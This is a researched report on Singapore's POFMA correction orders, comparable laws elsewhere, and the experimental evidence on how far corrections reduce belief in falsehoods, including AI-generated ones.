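# Whether mandated corrections can keep pace with AI-generated misinformation

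## What is a mandated correction, and what would keeping pace mean?

A mandated correction is a statement of the facts that a law, court or ministry orders the person who made a false claim, or the platform that carried it, to publish in response. The most used and best documented law of this kind is Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019, or POFMA. It predates ChatGPT by about three years, so its drafters had mostly human writers in mind. Software can now write, illustrate and reword falsehoods at almost no cost, and it is unclear whether corrections that each answer a single claim can keep pace.

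Singapore's response to a rumour at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how a mandated correction works. On 28 January 2020 several Facebook users posted that Woodlands MRT, a metro station, had closed for disinfection because of a suspected coronavirus case, and urged people to stay away, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Corrections and clarifications regarding falsehoods that Woodlands MRT closed for disinfection* (2020). The station was running normally. The same day the Minister for Transport had the POFMA Office, the government unit that administers the law, order Facebook to put a correction notice on two of the posts (POFMA Office, 2020).

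These notices are short. Facebook's first one, attached to a different post in November 2019, began by explaining that the company "is legally required to tell you" that the Singapore government says the post has false information. The BBC's *Facebook bows to Singapore's 'fake news' law with post 'correction'* reported that the notice sat at the bottom of the unaltered post and was visible only to users in Singapore. Speakers who receive an order post similar notices. In September 2025, the Singapore news site Mothership (2025) covered a TikTok user who had put up a plain text image stating that an earlier post "contained false statements of fact", followed by a link to the government's version. Readers are told that the post is false but must follow a link for the facts. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019) also allows a notice to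 contain only the verdict.

### Which claims, and which remedies

Misinformation needs a careful definition because much of the trouble comes from claims that aren't flatly false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), defines it as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, regardless of its source or intention". One of its examples is a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination, with a federal agency investigating. The headline was accurate, but it would lead readers to think the vaccine had killed him, and there was no evidence of that at the time.

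Disinformation is the narrower term, for falsehoods spread in order to deceive. Van der Linden and colleagues mostly avoid it because motive is hard to prove. Singapore's lawmakers got around this difficulty by leaving motive out, so a minister can order a correction from a person who had no reason to doubt the claim. Under the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online), a statement counts as false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part". The Act covers only statements that a reasonable person would take as representations of fact, so on paper it excludes opinions.

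People confuse mandated corrections with several other remedies that look similar to readers. Newspapers and fact-checking groups publish voluntary fact-checks of claims they choose, and nobody has to display their verdicts beside the original posts. A warning label marks a post's claim as false or disputed. Platforms mostly apply these labels under their own rules, and a label may give only the verdict. On X, formerly Twitter, users write and rate corrections through a system called Community Notes.

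Removal, by contrast, keeps new readers from seeing the claim but gives no answer to people who already believe it. POFMA includes powers to take down or block material, but its basic order, the correction direction, leaves the falsehood in place. According to the glossary in the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026), the speaker need not delete or edit anything. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information explained in *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office* that readers can look at both versions and "draw their own conclusions".

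An AI label shows that someone made or altered content with AI, not whether the content is true. A poster with an AI-drawn train and the correct opening hours would get the label, but the Woodlands rumour, which anyone could type by hand, would not. Koh and Chen make this point in *AI Governance Roundtable #4*, their report on a discussion that the research programme AI Singapore convened among officials, companies and academics. They also worry that once labels are common, people may start to assume that anything without one is true.

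Prebunking intervenes before people encounter a falsehood. Its usual form, psychological inoculation, warns people that someone may try to mislead them and refutes what that person is likely to claim. The refutation can target one claim ("you may hear that stations are closing; they are not, because...") or a technique that many falsehoods share, such as frightening people into acting before they check.

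### What generative AI changes

The Woodlands rumour would have taken its author a minute or two to type, and generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) can hardly improve on that. But it can also produce a convincing news clip about the closure, or a recording of a station manager confirming it, which used to take equipment and skill. Koh and Chen expect the quantity of misinformation to grow because imitating human work now takes so little money and effort.

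Variants also take little effort to produce with AI. The same person could have the rumour written for every station on the line, in each of Singapore's four official languages, in the style of a worried parent or a transport blogger. Under the bill, a correction order to a large platform could extend to "identical copies" of the offending material, but a reworded post is not an identical copy. Variants can also make the rumour more convincing, because people tend to find a claim truer the more often they see it, and versions posted by different accounts look like independent reports.

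On speed, it helps to separate production from spread. Generative AI shortens the time needed to make a falsehood, but how fast the falsehood then spreads depends largely on recommendation algorithms, which Koh and Chen treat as a separate technology with a separate effect. A minister's staff still have to find the claim, establish the facts and draft the notice.

The last change is that AI can write a rumour for one person. The rumour can name the reader's station and his daughter's school, and it can arrive as a private message that no official sees. Koh and Chen's main concern with such targeting is for people who are already vulnerable.

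None of this makes people believe a falsehood. A thousand posts that nobody opens do no harm, and Koh and Chen conclude that AI-generated misinformation is harmful because it is untrue, regardless of how it was made. But the volume is no longer hypothetical. In March 2026, MDDI (2026) told Singapore's parliament that YouTube accounts had published "a large volume of AI-generated videos" with fabricated claims. It was answering an opposition member who had asked why one such video had received no correction direction.

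### Five ways to fall behind

Keeping pace is more usefully defined as continuing to remove about the same share of the false belief that falsehoods cause, even as those falsehoods multiply. It can't mean correcting everything, because no system has ever done that. The starting level also matters, since a system that removed very little false belief to begin with could pass this test. The share removed depends on five quantities.

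*Coverage* is the share of falsehoods that receive any correction. *Delay* is the time from a falsehood's publication to its correction. A claim about a station closure matters for only hours, so a correction the next morning is nearly useless, while a claim about vaccines may circulate for years.

*Reach* is the share of the people who saw the falsehood who also see the correction. Views from people who never saw the falsehood don't add to reach, and might introduce a few of them to it. Singapore's parliament discussed the difficulty of reaching the right people in August 2023, in an exchange that the Leader of the Opposition's site reproduces as *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website* (2023). The government had ordered Asia Sentinel, an online news site, to put a notice on its home page as well as on the offending article. Pritam Singh, the opposition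 leader, called that overreach. Janil Puthucheary, answering for the government, replied that nobody rereads a newspaper from three or four days ago, so a correction printed beside the old article would miss the people it was for. He also conceded that even a home-page notice was unlikely to reach them all.

Platforms can reach the people who saw a claim better than a website can, because they know which users viewed which posts. After the comedian Sammy Obeid did not comply with a correction direction, MDDI had Meta and X send a notice to every user in Singapore who "had accessed, or will access" his posts. Notifying the users who had already accessed the posts is the more important part, because the longer a correction is delayed, the more of the audience has already seen them.

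*Belief effect* is how much seeing a correction lowers a person's belief in the falsehood. *Durability* is the share of that effect that remains after days or weeks. Corrections fade mainly because people forget them or forget that the source was credible. Even while a correction is fresh, people can show what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which they accept that the claim was false but go on reasoning as if some of it were true. A commuter may know that Woodlands station never closed and still take the bus, with a vague sense that something happened there. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute this to people failing to fully work the correction into their understanding of events, or to recall it when it matters.

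Failure in any one of the five can undo success in the others. Suppose a message in a school's parent chats on Sunday falsely says the school will shut on Thursday to repair a burst pipe. The head teacher writes to every family that evening with a clear explanation, and if she does all this well, nearly every child turns up. But any one of five failures could keep children at home, even if she did everything else well. She might never hear of a second message that blames a gas leak, which is a failure of coverage. She might hear of the pipe rumour late and send her letter at ten on Thursday. She might send it on Sunday, but to the school's email list, which the parents in the chats rarely open. The letter might reach everyone in time but only ask them to ignore rumours, and they might trust the friend who forwarded the message more than the school. Or the letter might convince them on Sunday,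 but by Thursday they remember only the burst pipe.

Generative AI affects some of these quantities more than others. Variants threaten coverage most directly, and faster production makes any given delay more harmful. Private, tailored messages threaten reach because a ministry can't correct messages it can't see, and they may weaken the effect on belief if a generic notice has to answer a personal story. Durability seems least affected, although new versions of an old claim could revive it after the correction has faded.

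### How experiments measure belief

Most of the evidence on belief effect comes from randomised experiments. Researchers show people a false claim, then randomly split them into a group that also sees a correction and a control group that doesn't. Because the split is random, a later difference in average belief larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the correction. Some studies add a group that never sees the false claim, and its average belief is the level a perfect correction would restore.

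Belief here means a rating, typically an answer to "How accurate do you find this headline?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 or 7 (very). Other researchers ask how reliable, trustworthy or manipulative the headline is, or simply whether it is real or fake. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) tested whether the choice matters and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*. They split 2,622 Americans among eight versions of the question and had all of them rate the same twenty headlines, ten real and ten generated by GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI.

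To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert the result to a standardised effect size, written d. It is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average:

d = (control group's average − corrected group's average) ÷ standard deviation

In a made-up example, a control group rates a falsehood 4.5 on average on a 7-point scale, a corrected group rates it 3.9, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the corrected group believes the falsehood less than about 66% of the control group does. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some papers subtract the other way round, so a successful correction has a negative d. The value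 of d doesn't show how many people changed their minds, since a few large shifts and many slight ones can give the same average.

An experiment like this can measure the belief effect, and durability too if the researchers question participants again weeks later. Its bigger limitation is that it shows the correction to every participant, often within minutes of the falsehood. This sets coverage, delay and reach near their best possible values, which no ministry will achieve outside the laboratory.

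Lower belief in falsehoods isn't enough on its own, either. Suppose people initially rate true headlines 5.0 and false ones 3.5. One warning lowers the rating for false headlines to 2.9 and leaves the rating for true ones at 5.0. Another also lowers the rating for false headlines to 2.9, but it lowers the rating for true ones to 4.4. The two warnings would look equally effective to someone who measured only the false headlines, even though the second just made people doubt all headlines by the same amount.

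Discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, distinguishes the two warnings. In this example, the first warning raises it from 1.5 to 2.1, while the second leaves it at 1.5. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that discernment should be the main outcome in most studies. They point out that disbelieving a true report about a vaccine can do as much damage as believing a false one, and that true news is far more common online, so a general loss of trust mostly affects accurate reports.

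Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a little extra doubt about a true but slanted headline may be healthy, since reputable outlets sometimes sensationalise. Guay and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption in their own measure, which treats believing one true item as exactly as valuable as rejecting one false item. They write that researchers who weigh the two differently should set the weights before running the experiment. They also want the true and false ratings reported separately, because an intervention that makes people more trusting of everything can produce the same discernment score as one that makes them warier of everything.

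## What can correction laws order, and how often are they used?

In Singapore, a minister, not a court, initiates a mandated correction. Under the Act, which the legal site LawPlayer reproduces, any minister may have the POFMA Office issue a correction direction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister is "of the opinion" that the direction is in the public interest.

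A statement counts as communicated if one person in Singapore can open it online, wherever the speaker lives. A minister can order a correction even after the author has edited the statement or taken it down.

The law lists six public-interest grounds: Singapore's security; public health, safety, finances or "tranquillity"; friendly relations with other countries; the outcome of an election or referendum; hostility between groups; and public confidence in the government and other state bodies. The list isn't exhaustive, and a direction need only be "necessary or expedient" for one of these ends. A rumour that a metro station has closed for disinfection easily qualifies, while a false story about a singer's divorce probably doesn't. In *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, Goh (2024) reviewed nearly five years of orders for the Straits Times newspaper and found that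 ministers mostly relied on two grounds: public health and order, and confidence in the government.

The minister whose field the falsehood concerns decides whether to act, MDDI (2024) told parliament, and expert staff help to assess the claim, its context and the harm it could do. The home affairs minister therefore judges claims about executions, which his own ministry carries out. Senior civil servants take over during election campaigns. In the 2020 general election they issued 20 correction directions between the start of the campaign and polling day, by Goh's count.

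### What the speaker has to publish

The direction sets the notice's wording, placement and deadline. The notice must contain a statement that the claim is false, the government's statement of the facts (or a link to it), or both. Its format varies by platform, according to the POFMA Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The speaker pays the cost of complying.

The minister may direct a speaker to put a notice beside every copy of the claim that the speaker has published, and beside any "substantially similar" statement. On paper this deals with rewording better than an order to a platform, which can extend only to identical copies. But the direction covers only what that one speaker publishes. If a neighbour rewords the Woodlands rumour, the minister has to issue another direction to him.

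### Contesting or refusing a direction

A speaker who disagrees must first ask the minister who ordered the correction to change or cancel it. The speaker can appeal to the High Court only if the minister refuses. The notice has to stay up in the meantime unless the speaker makes a plausible case that complying is technically impossible.

The court may set a direction aside on three grounds: the speaker didn't communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or isn't a statement of fact, or complying is technically impossible. Government spokespeople told Goh that the courts have "the final say" over whether a direction was correctly issued, but on appeal that applies only to the first of the minister's two conditions, not to the second, that the correction is in the public interest. In a case brought by the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, the Court of Appeal ruled in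 2021 that the Act is constitutional and that the person who made the statement bears the burden of proof.

Few recipients have asked ministers to change or cancel an order. Goh reported 17 such applications between October 2019 and June 2024, a period with 163 orders of all kinds. Three asked only for changes because the recipients couldn't comply for technical reasons, and ministers granted all three. The other 14 sought cancellation, and one succeeded. It came from East Asia Forum, an Australian site, after the offending article's author had asked for its removal and publicly apologised.

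In nearly five years, eight of the 13 unsuccessful applicants appealed to the High Court, and none won outright. Judges dismissed six of the appeals and one appellant withdrew. The Singapore Democratic Party won in part, and the government then issued a new direction to correct the falsehood.

That record could mean that ministers choose clear falsehoods, or that the grounds for a challenge are so narrow and litigation so unattractive that people with a decent case don't go to court. The numbers are consistent with either explanation. MDDI (2026) points out that The Online Citizen, a news site often critical of the government, lost all three of its court challenges and left 20 other directions undisputed. But a small publisher might leave a direction undisputed because it agrees, or because it can't afford another lawyer.

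Refusing to comply with a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An individual faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both, and an organisation faces a fine of up to S$500,000. A pending appeal is not a defence. A speaker who complies faces no criminal penalty under the direction, but the Act separately makes it a crime to spread a harmful falsehood while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is false. That offence carries up to five years in prison, or ten if the person used a bot or a fake account to spread the falsehood faster.

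Prosecutions are rare. Kokila Annamalai, a campaigner against the death penalty, became the second person charged under POFMA in April 2026, according to Mothership's *S'pore activist Kokila Annamalai to be charged* (2026). She had posted on Facebook and X in October 2024 about the legal process for prisoners awaiting execution. Kok (2024), in *Anti-death penalty activist faces Pofma Office probe for defying correction order*, reported that she didn't post the correction notice despite repeated reminders and didn't challenge the direction in court. Human Rights Watch's *Singapore* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and CIVICUS, called on the government to drop the charge. She has contested the charge, and CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* described her trial as the first of its kind.

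Readers of her posts could see a correction before the trial. The direction to her was dated 5 October 2024. Six days later, the minister also required Meta and X to alert users who had seen the posts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024).

### Orders to platforms and repeat offenders

A targeted correction direction, the order Meta and X received, makes a platform show the notice to everyone in Singapore who opens the falsehood. It works even if the speaker is unknown or won't cooperate. The Act also requires these notices to be "easily perceived", which means conspicuous, close to the claim where possible, and readable without following a link, though the underlying facts can sit behind one. No equivalent rule covers a speaker's own notice, so its visibility depends on what the direction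 specifies. If a platform produces a poor notice, the minister can order it to fix the problem, and the platform commits an offence only if it ignores that order. A platform that disobeys a direction can be fined up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continues after conviction. Goh found that every platform had complied.

The full set of orders is longer, and ministers have never used some of it. These are the POFMA Office's totals up to 1 July 2026:

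| Order | Who must act | What it requires | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The speaker | Publish a notice; the falsehood may stay up | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried the falsehood | Show a notice to users who open it | 39 |
| General correction direction | Designated platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Carry a notice to users or readers generally | 5 |
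| Stop communication direction | The speaker | Take the falsehood down in Singapore | 0 |
| Disabling direction | The platform that carried the falsehood | Block the falsehood in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | Designated platforms | Shut out fake or bot-run accounts | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet service providers | Block a website or page in Singapore | 5 |
| Access disabling order | The platform | Block a "declared online location" that breaks its conditions | 3 |

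Correction is the normal response, and the POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* page reserves stop communication and disabling directions for "more serious cases". Both have a count of zero, but the system is harsher than that suggests, because the eight blocking and disabling orders also cut readers off and can remove a whole site or page rather than one false post. These orders typically follow noncompliance. In February 2020, for example, Facebook had to block users in Singapore from the page of States Times Review, an anti-government outlet. The company complied but called the order disproportionate.

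Given this report's focus on AI-made falsehoods, the disuse of the account restriction direction is the most surprising. It lets a minister bar fake or automated accounts from a platform if they have spread a falsehood or taken part in a coordinated campaign to mislead. It could stop a network of accounts without a separate correction for each post. But the minister must first determine that each account is fake or bot-run, so the direction doesn't cover people who post AI-written falsehoods by hand from their own genuine accounts.

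According to Goh, officials usually issue a correction direction first, then a targeted one to the platform if the speaker hasn't put up the notice within about a day. If the post is on an independent website, an access blocking order may follow instead. Some cases are resolved without a direction. In October 2021 the home affairs ministry wrote to eight people and a Facebook page that had misrepresented its minister's remarks in parliament. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only the activist Jolovan Wham received a direction. The official totals therefore leave out some corrections that the threat of the law may have produced.

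If a publisher keeps offending, the minister can make its whole site or social media page a "declared online location". The site or page must have carried at least three different falsehoods that are already under directions and first appeared there in the previous six months. The operator may then have to warn visitors and must not make money from the site, and other people must not fund its falsehoods. A declaration lasts at most two years. By July 2026 ministers had declared 27 locations, and 16 of those declarations had expired.

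Goh's figures suggest why the Act has a tool for repeat offenders. Three recipients accounted for 60 of the 163 orders to June 2024: Alex Tan, who ran States Times Review, with 27; The Online Citizen and its successor site with 21; and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, leader of the Reform Party, with 12. Jeyaretnam complied with every order and kept posting. The Online Citizen's pages became declared locations in July 2023 and again in July 2025, and in June 2026 the ministry said it would declare two more websites. One was an alternative site for The Online Citizen. CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026) reported that the publisher had created both to get around the law.

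On 23 March 2026, the government directed The Online Citizen to publish its correction in The Straits Times as well as online, using a power in the law's section on correction directions. MDDI said it did this because falsehoods spread through conversation and influence people who never saw the original post. The following month, MDDI (2026) told parliament it would decide on print notices case by case.

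The argument is reasonable, since a correction attached to a web page can't reach someone who heard the claim in conversation. But many newspaper readers never heard the claim, and the ministry didn't estimate in either of its statements how many had.

### How often ministers use the law

The Act came into force on 2 October 2019, so the totals to July 2026 cover six years and nine months. In that time the POFMA Office counted 92 cases, or just under 14 a year. A case can involve several orders. The three kinds of correction direction add up to 190, or about 28 a year. Roughly 22 a year went to speakers and six a year to individual platforms.

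Use has been uneven, peaking in 2020 with 65 orders of all kinds, many of them about Covid-19 or the election. The next busiest year was 2023, with 43 orders, partly because of a controversy over two ministers' rental of state-owned houses on Ridout Road and partly because ministers declared many online locations.

Goh's count from June 2024 and the official count from July 2026 show the rough trend, if the newspaper and the POFMA Office counted in the same way. Total correction directions to speakers rose from 113 to 146, or about 16 a year, compared with 24 a year before June 2024. Targeted directions to platforms rose from 20 to 39, or about nine a year, compared with four before. The number of general directions stayed at five. Ministers seem to rely more on platforms than they used to, perhaps because more speakers refuse or are hard to identify.

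The yearly number of correction orders fell slightly over the two years in which generative AI became an everyday tool. The number of cases, however, rose from about 12 a year to about 15. The POFMA Office counted 38 cases from the start of 2020 to March 2023, 21 of them about Covid-19, which leaves 54 for the other three and a half years. By either measure, ministers deal with one or two cases a month.

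### Replies, corrective advertising and removal elsewhere

Singapore's law is unusual in letting a minister decide what is false and order the speaker or the platform to publish a correction. Other countries have compelled corrections for much longer, but they usually leave the decision to someone other than a minister.

In much of Europe, people can demand space to answer stories about them. The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires member states to provide a right of reply, or an equivalent remedy, when a television programme damages someone's reputation or other legitimate interests by stating incorrect facts. France's press law of 1881 goes further, requiring a newspaper to print a reply from anyone it names, whether or not the story was wrong. A daily has three days to do so. German press laws also don't require the person to prove that the original was false.

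A right of reply requires the outlet that made a claim to publish a response written by the injured party rather than the state. No official has to judge what is true, but the reply may itself be false. The right does little against a rumour about a virus or a closed station, which may injure nobody in particular. It also transfers poorly to social media. France extended the right to online publications in 2004, but a 2007 decree excludes services where people can post their own response directly.

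In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that attacked them. It ruled in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that the law interfered with editors' choices about what to publish. US law allows compelled corrections mainly in advertising, where constitutional protection is weaker. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered the maker of Listerine to state in future advertisements that the mouthwash would not help prevent colds or sore throats. A federal appeals court upheld the core of that order in 1977, and the company had to include the statement until it had spent about $10 million on advertising.

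In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, issued a broader order against tobacco companies. She found that they had deceived the public about smoking and told them to publish corrective statements. After years of litigation over the wording, the statements began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017. Both orders bound the speaker and came only after formal proceedings, which give a company a fuller hearing than a POFMA recipient gets. An eleven-year process is too slow to counter a rumour, though it suits a deception that an industry kept up for decades.

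A 2023 amendment to India's internet rules provided for a government fact-check unit to identify false or misleading content about the central government's business. Platforms that kept hosting such content risked losing their legal protection from liability for what users post. The rule didn't prescribe a correction notice, so the safest course for a platform was to remove the post. The government formally set up the unit in March 2024, but the Supreme Court suspended it a day later while a challenge was pending in the Bombay High Court, where two judges had already split on the case. A third judge sided with the challengers in September 2024, and the High Court struck the rule down.

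Singapore also orders the removal of some falsehoods about private people. In July 2026, its Online Safety Commission had TikTok take down a post that falsely blamed a fitness instructor for a politician's resignation, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission orders removal of TikTok post* (2026). A correction notice would have left the accusation and her name online.

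## How far do corrections and warning labels reduce belief?

A correction direction leaves the falsehood online, so its value depends on how the notice affects readers. Experiments suggest that a notice would have a useful but fairly modest effect. People who read a correction believe the falsehood less than people who read only the falsehood. But the correction rarely eliminates the belief, and half or more of the gain is usually gone within two weeks. Almost all of this evidence comes from fact-checks by journalists or corrections that researchers wrote, not from notices that a government ordered.

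### The size of the effect

In 2021 the American political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published simultaneous experiments from Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks, two of them in all four countries, for a total of 28 experiments, the count given in *Fact-checking works* (2024), an article by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. They randomly assigned participants to see nothing, a falsehood, or a falsehood followed by its fact-check. The fact-checks lowered belief in the falsehoods by at least 0.59 points on a 5-point scale, while the falsehoods alone raised it by less than 0.07.

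A correction can remove more belief than the falsehood added, probably because real falsehoods have already circulated, or at least sound plausible, before researchers test them. Many participants already half believe the claim, and the fact-check lowers that earlier belief too.

The same thing happened in the United States during the last two months of the 2020 election campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 participants, using 21 widely shared falsehoods and the matching articles from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Participants rated each claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Reading the falsehood raised the rating by 4.3 points on average, and reading the fact-check afterwards lowered it by 10.5. Participants who read both therefore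 rated the claims about six points lower than people who had read neither.

Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the facts, but when a fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their own side, Democrats moved further than Republicans. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have seen their side's false claims more often before the experiment, or may have trusted PolitiFact less.

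Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, give a wider range of answers. Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 results on political misinformation, covering 20,963 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.29. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, found an effect about four times as large, with a d of 1.14 to 1.33. But the falsehoods in those experiments also had a very large effect, with a d of 2.41 to 3.08. Most participants had therefore probably first met the story in the laboratory, and newly formed beliefs are easier to correct.

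A dispute about science misinformation has made the research on corrections look more pessimistic than it is. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". The corrected version of the paper gives an effect of d = 0.11, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this null result came from pooling two different quantities.

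Averaging a correction's effect with the false belief that persists, as if they were opposites, can hide the correction's benefit. Suppose people who never hear a claim rate their belief in it at 2 out of 7, people who hear it rate their belief at 5, and people who hear it and then read a correction rate theirs at 3.5. The correction has lowered belief by 1.5 points, and 1.5 points of false belief remain. Averaging these as +1.5 and −1.5 gives zero, even though the correction removed half of the false belief. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two quantities in Chan and Albarracín's data and found clear evidence of both, with a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39.

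Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling on the grounds that they had wanted to know whether corrections eliminate belief in a falsehood or only reduce it, and that only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities. They also noted that they had reported the correction effect separately, at d = 0.39. Both sides agree that corrections lower belief in false science claims but leave a good deal of it in place. Judging by those figures, a correction in the laboratory removes very roughly half of the belief that a falsehood creates.

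The estimate of 0.39 may be a little high. Chan and Albarracín noticed that weak results were missing from the published correction studies, probably because researchers don't publish corrections that fail. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because the underlying studies are too different. That is a fair warning against treating the averages as precise. Still, if d is between 0.3 and 0.4, about 62% to 66% of people who didn't read a correction believe the falsehood more strongly than the average person who did.

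Some beliefs change less than that. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz that estimated the average effect of interventions against conspiracy theories at 0.16. The meta-analysis covered many kinds of intervention, not only corrections.

AI authorship does not seem to make a falsehood harder to correct. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) compared false text written by AI with false text written by a human in an experiment with about 620 people. Participants relied on the two about equally in their later reasoning, and a debunking message reduced their reliance on the AI-written version. The experiment tested one message at a time, so it can't show what happens when people see dozens.

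### Why a falsehood can outlast its correction

The classic demonstration of the continued influence effect used an imaginary warehouse fire. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about the fire. Early on, people read that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a storage closet. They later read a correction that the closet had been empty. When asked questions that didn't mention the closet, such as what might have caused the explosions, many people still answered with the paint or the gas, even though they could recall the correction when asked about it directly.

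Psychologists disagree about why this happens. On one account, people build a causal story, and a bare correction removes part of it without offering a replacement. Once they learn that the closet was empty, they have no explanation for the explosions. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) describes how people in this position often prefer a complete but wrong story to an incomplete one. On a rival account, people remember both the falsehood and the correction, but a question about the explosions brings the paint to mind without the correction. A third possibility is that people don't fully believe the correction, perhaps because they wonder why anybody would have reported the paint if it wasn't there.

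Corrections work better when they offer a replacement explanation, as the causal-story account predicts. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared four corrections in an experiment with about 200 people, scoring how much each person's answers relied on the falsehood. Corrections that supplied another cause lowered the score by about 2.5 points, whether they denied the false detail directly or only alluded to it. A direct denial without another cause lowered it by 1.9 points. People who read a vague correction without another cause relied on the falsehood as much as people who read no correction.

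The memory account also has support. In *You don't have to tell a story!*, participants remembered less of the material after a delay, and the corrections became less effective over the same period. Both accounts could be right, with the missing explanation mattering at first and forgetting later.

Less evidence supports the idea that people need to know where the falsehood came from. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told some participants that the false detail was an honest mistake and others that it was a deliberate lie. Neither explanation worked better than just identifying the detail as false.

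How much a falsehood seems to influence people after a correction also depends on how researchers measure it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes an experiment in which 166 people answered closed questions instead of writing their own explanations. Those who had read the falsehood and its correction relied on the falsehood no more than those who had read only the correction. Each group had only about 55 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

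These findings suggest that the shorter POFMA notices are weak corrections. A notice stating that a post "contained false statements of fact", followed by a link, doesn't identify the false statement or explain what happened instead. It is slightly more specific than the correction that did nothing, but much less specific than the ones that worked best. In the Woodlands case, the ideal notice would say that trains were running normally and explain what had started the rumour. The Act already lets a minister put the facts in the notice itself, so this weakness comes from how the notices are drafted rather than from the law.

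Beyond that, the format of a correction seems to have a limited effect. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) concluded this in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, and corrections written as stories did no better than plain ones in *You don't have to tell a story!*. Video may be an exception. Climate Matters' *Does Fact-Checking Really Work?*, a University of Hamburg blog post, describes a German experiment by Viorela Dan and Renita Coleman (2025) in which video fact-checks corrected misconceptions better than text did, especially among people who started out wrong or unsure. This matters if falsehoods increasingly arrive as AI-generated video while corrections are still text with a link.

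Corrections also worked less well in *Debunking* when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the falsehood. A commuter who has spent the morning explaining to colleagues why Woodlands must have closed will be harder to correct than one who only glanced at the post.

### The backfire effect

For some years, many people thought that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction came to believe the claim more strongly. If this "backfire effect" were common, a law requiring corrections would reinforce the false beliefs it targeted.

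The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets, isn't common. Wood and Porter (2019) looked for it across 52 corrections and 10,100 people, and The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a blog post on the research, reports that they could not produce it once. None of the fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues tested backfired either. Van der Linden and colleagues call such effects "fairly rare", and corrections from political opponents may be an exception.

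Because a correction has to repeat the falsehood, people may later remember the claim but forget that it was false. This risk should be greatest for people who had never heard the claim. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested this. In one of its experiments, with about 940 people, participants who had seen neither the claim nor a correction scored 5.01 on a measure of how far they reasoned as if the claim were true. Those who had just read a fact-check of the unfamiliar claim scored 3.65, and those who had read it a week earlier scored 4.99, almost the same as participants who had seen neither.

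The fact-check did not harm readers who were new to the falsehood, but it had no benefit for them after a week. This suggests that the correction Singapore ordered printed in The Straits Times probably didn't lead readers who hadn't seen the falsehood to believe it, but the notice is unlikely to have protected them for more than a few days. Results on how long protection lasts vary. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections still reduced reliance on falsehoods after a delay, but by much less than they had immediately.

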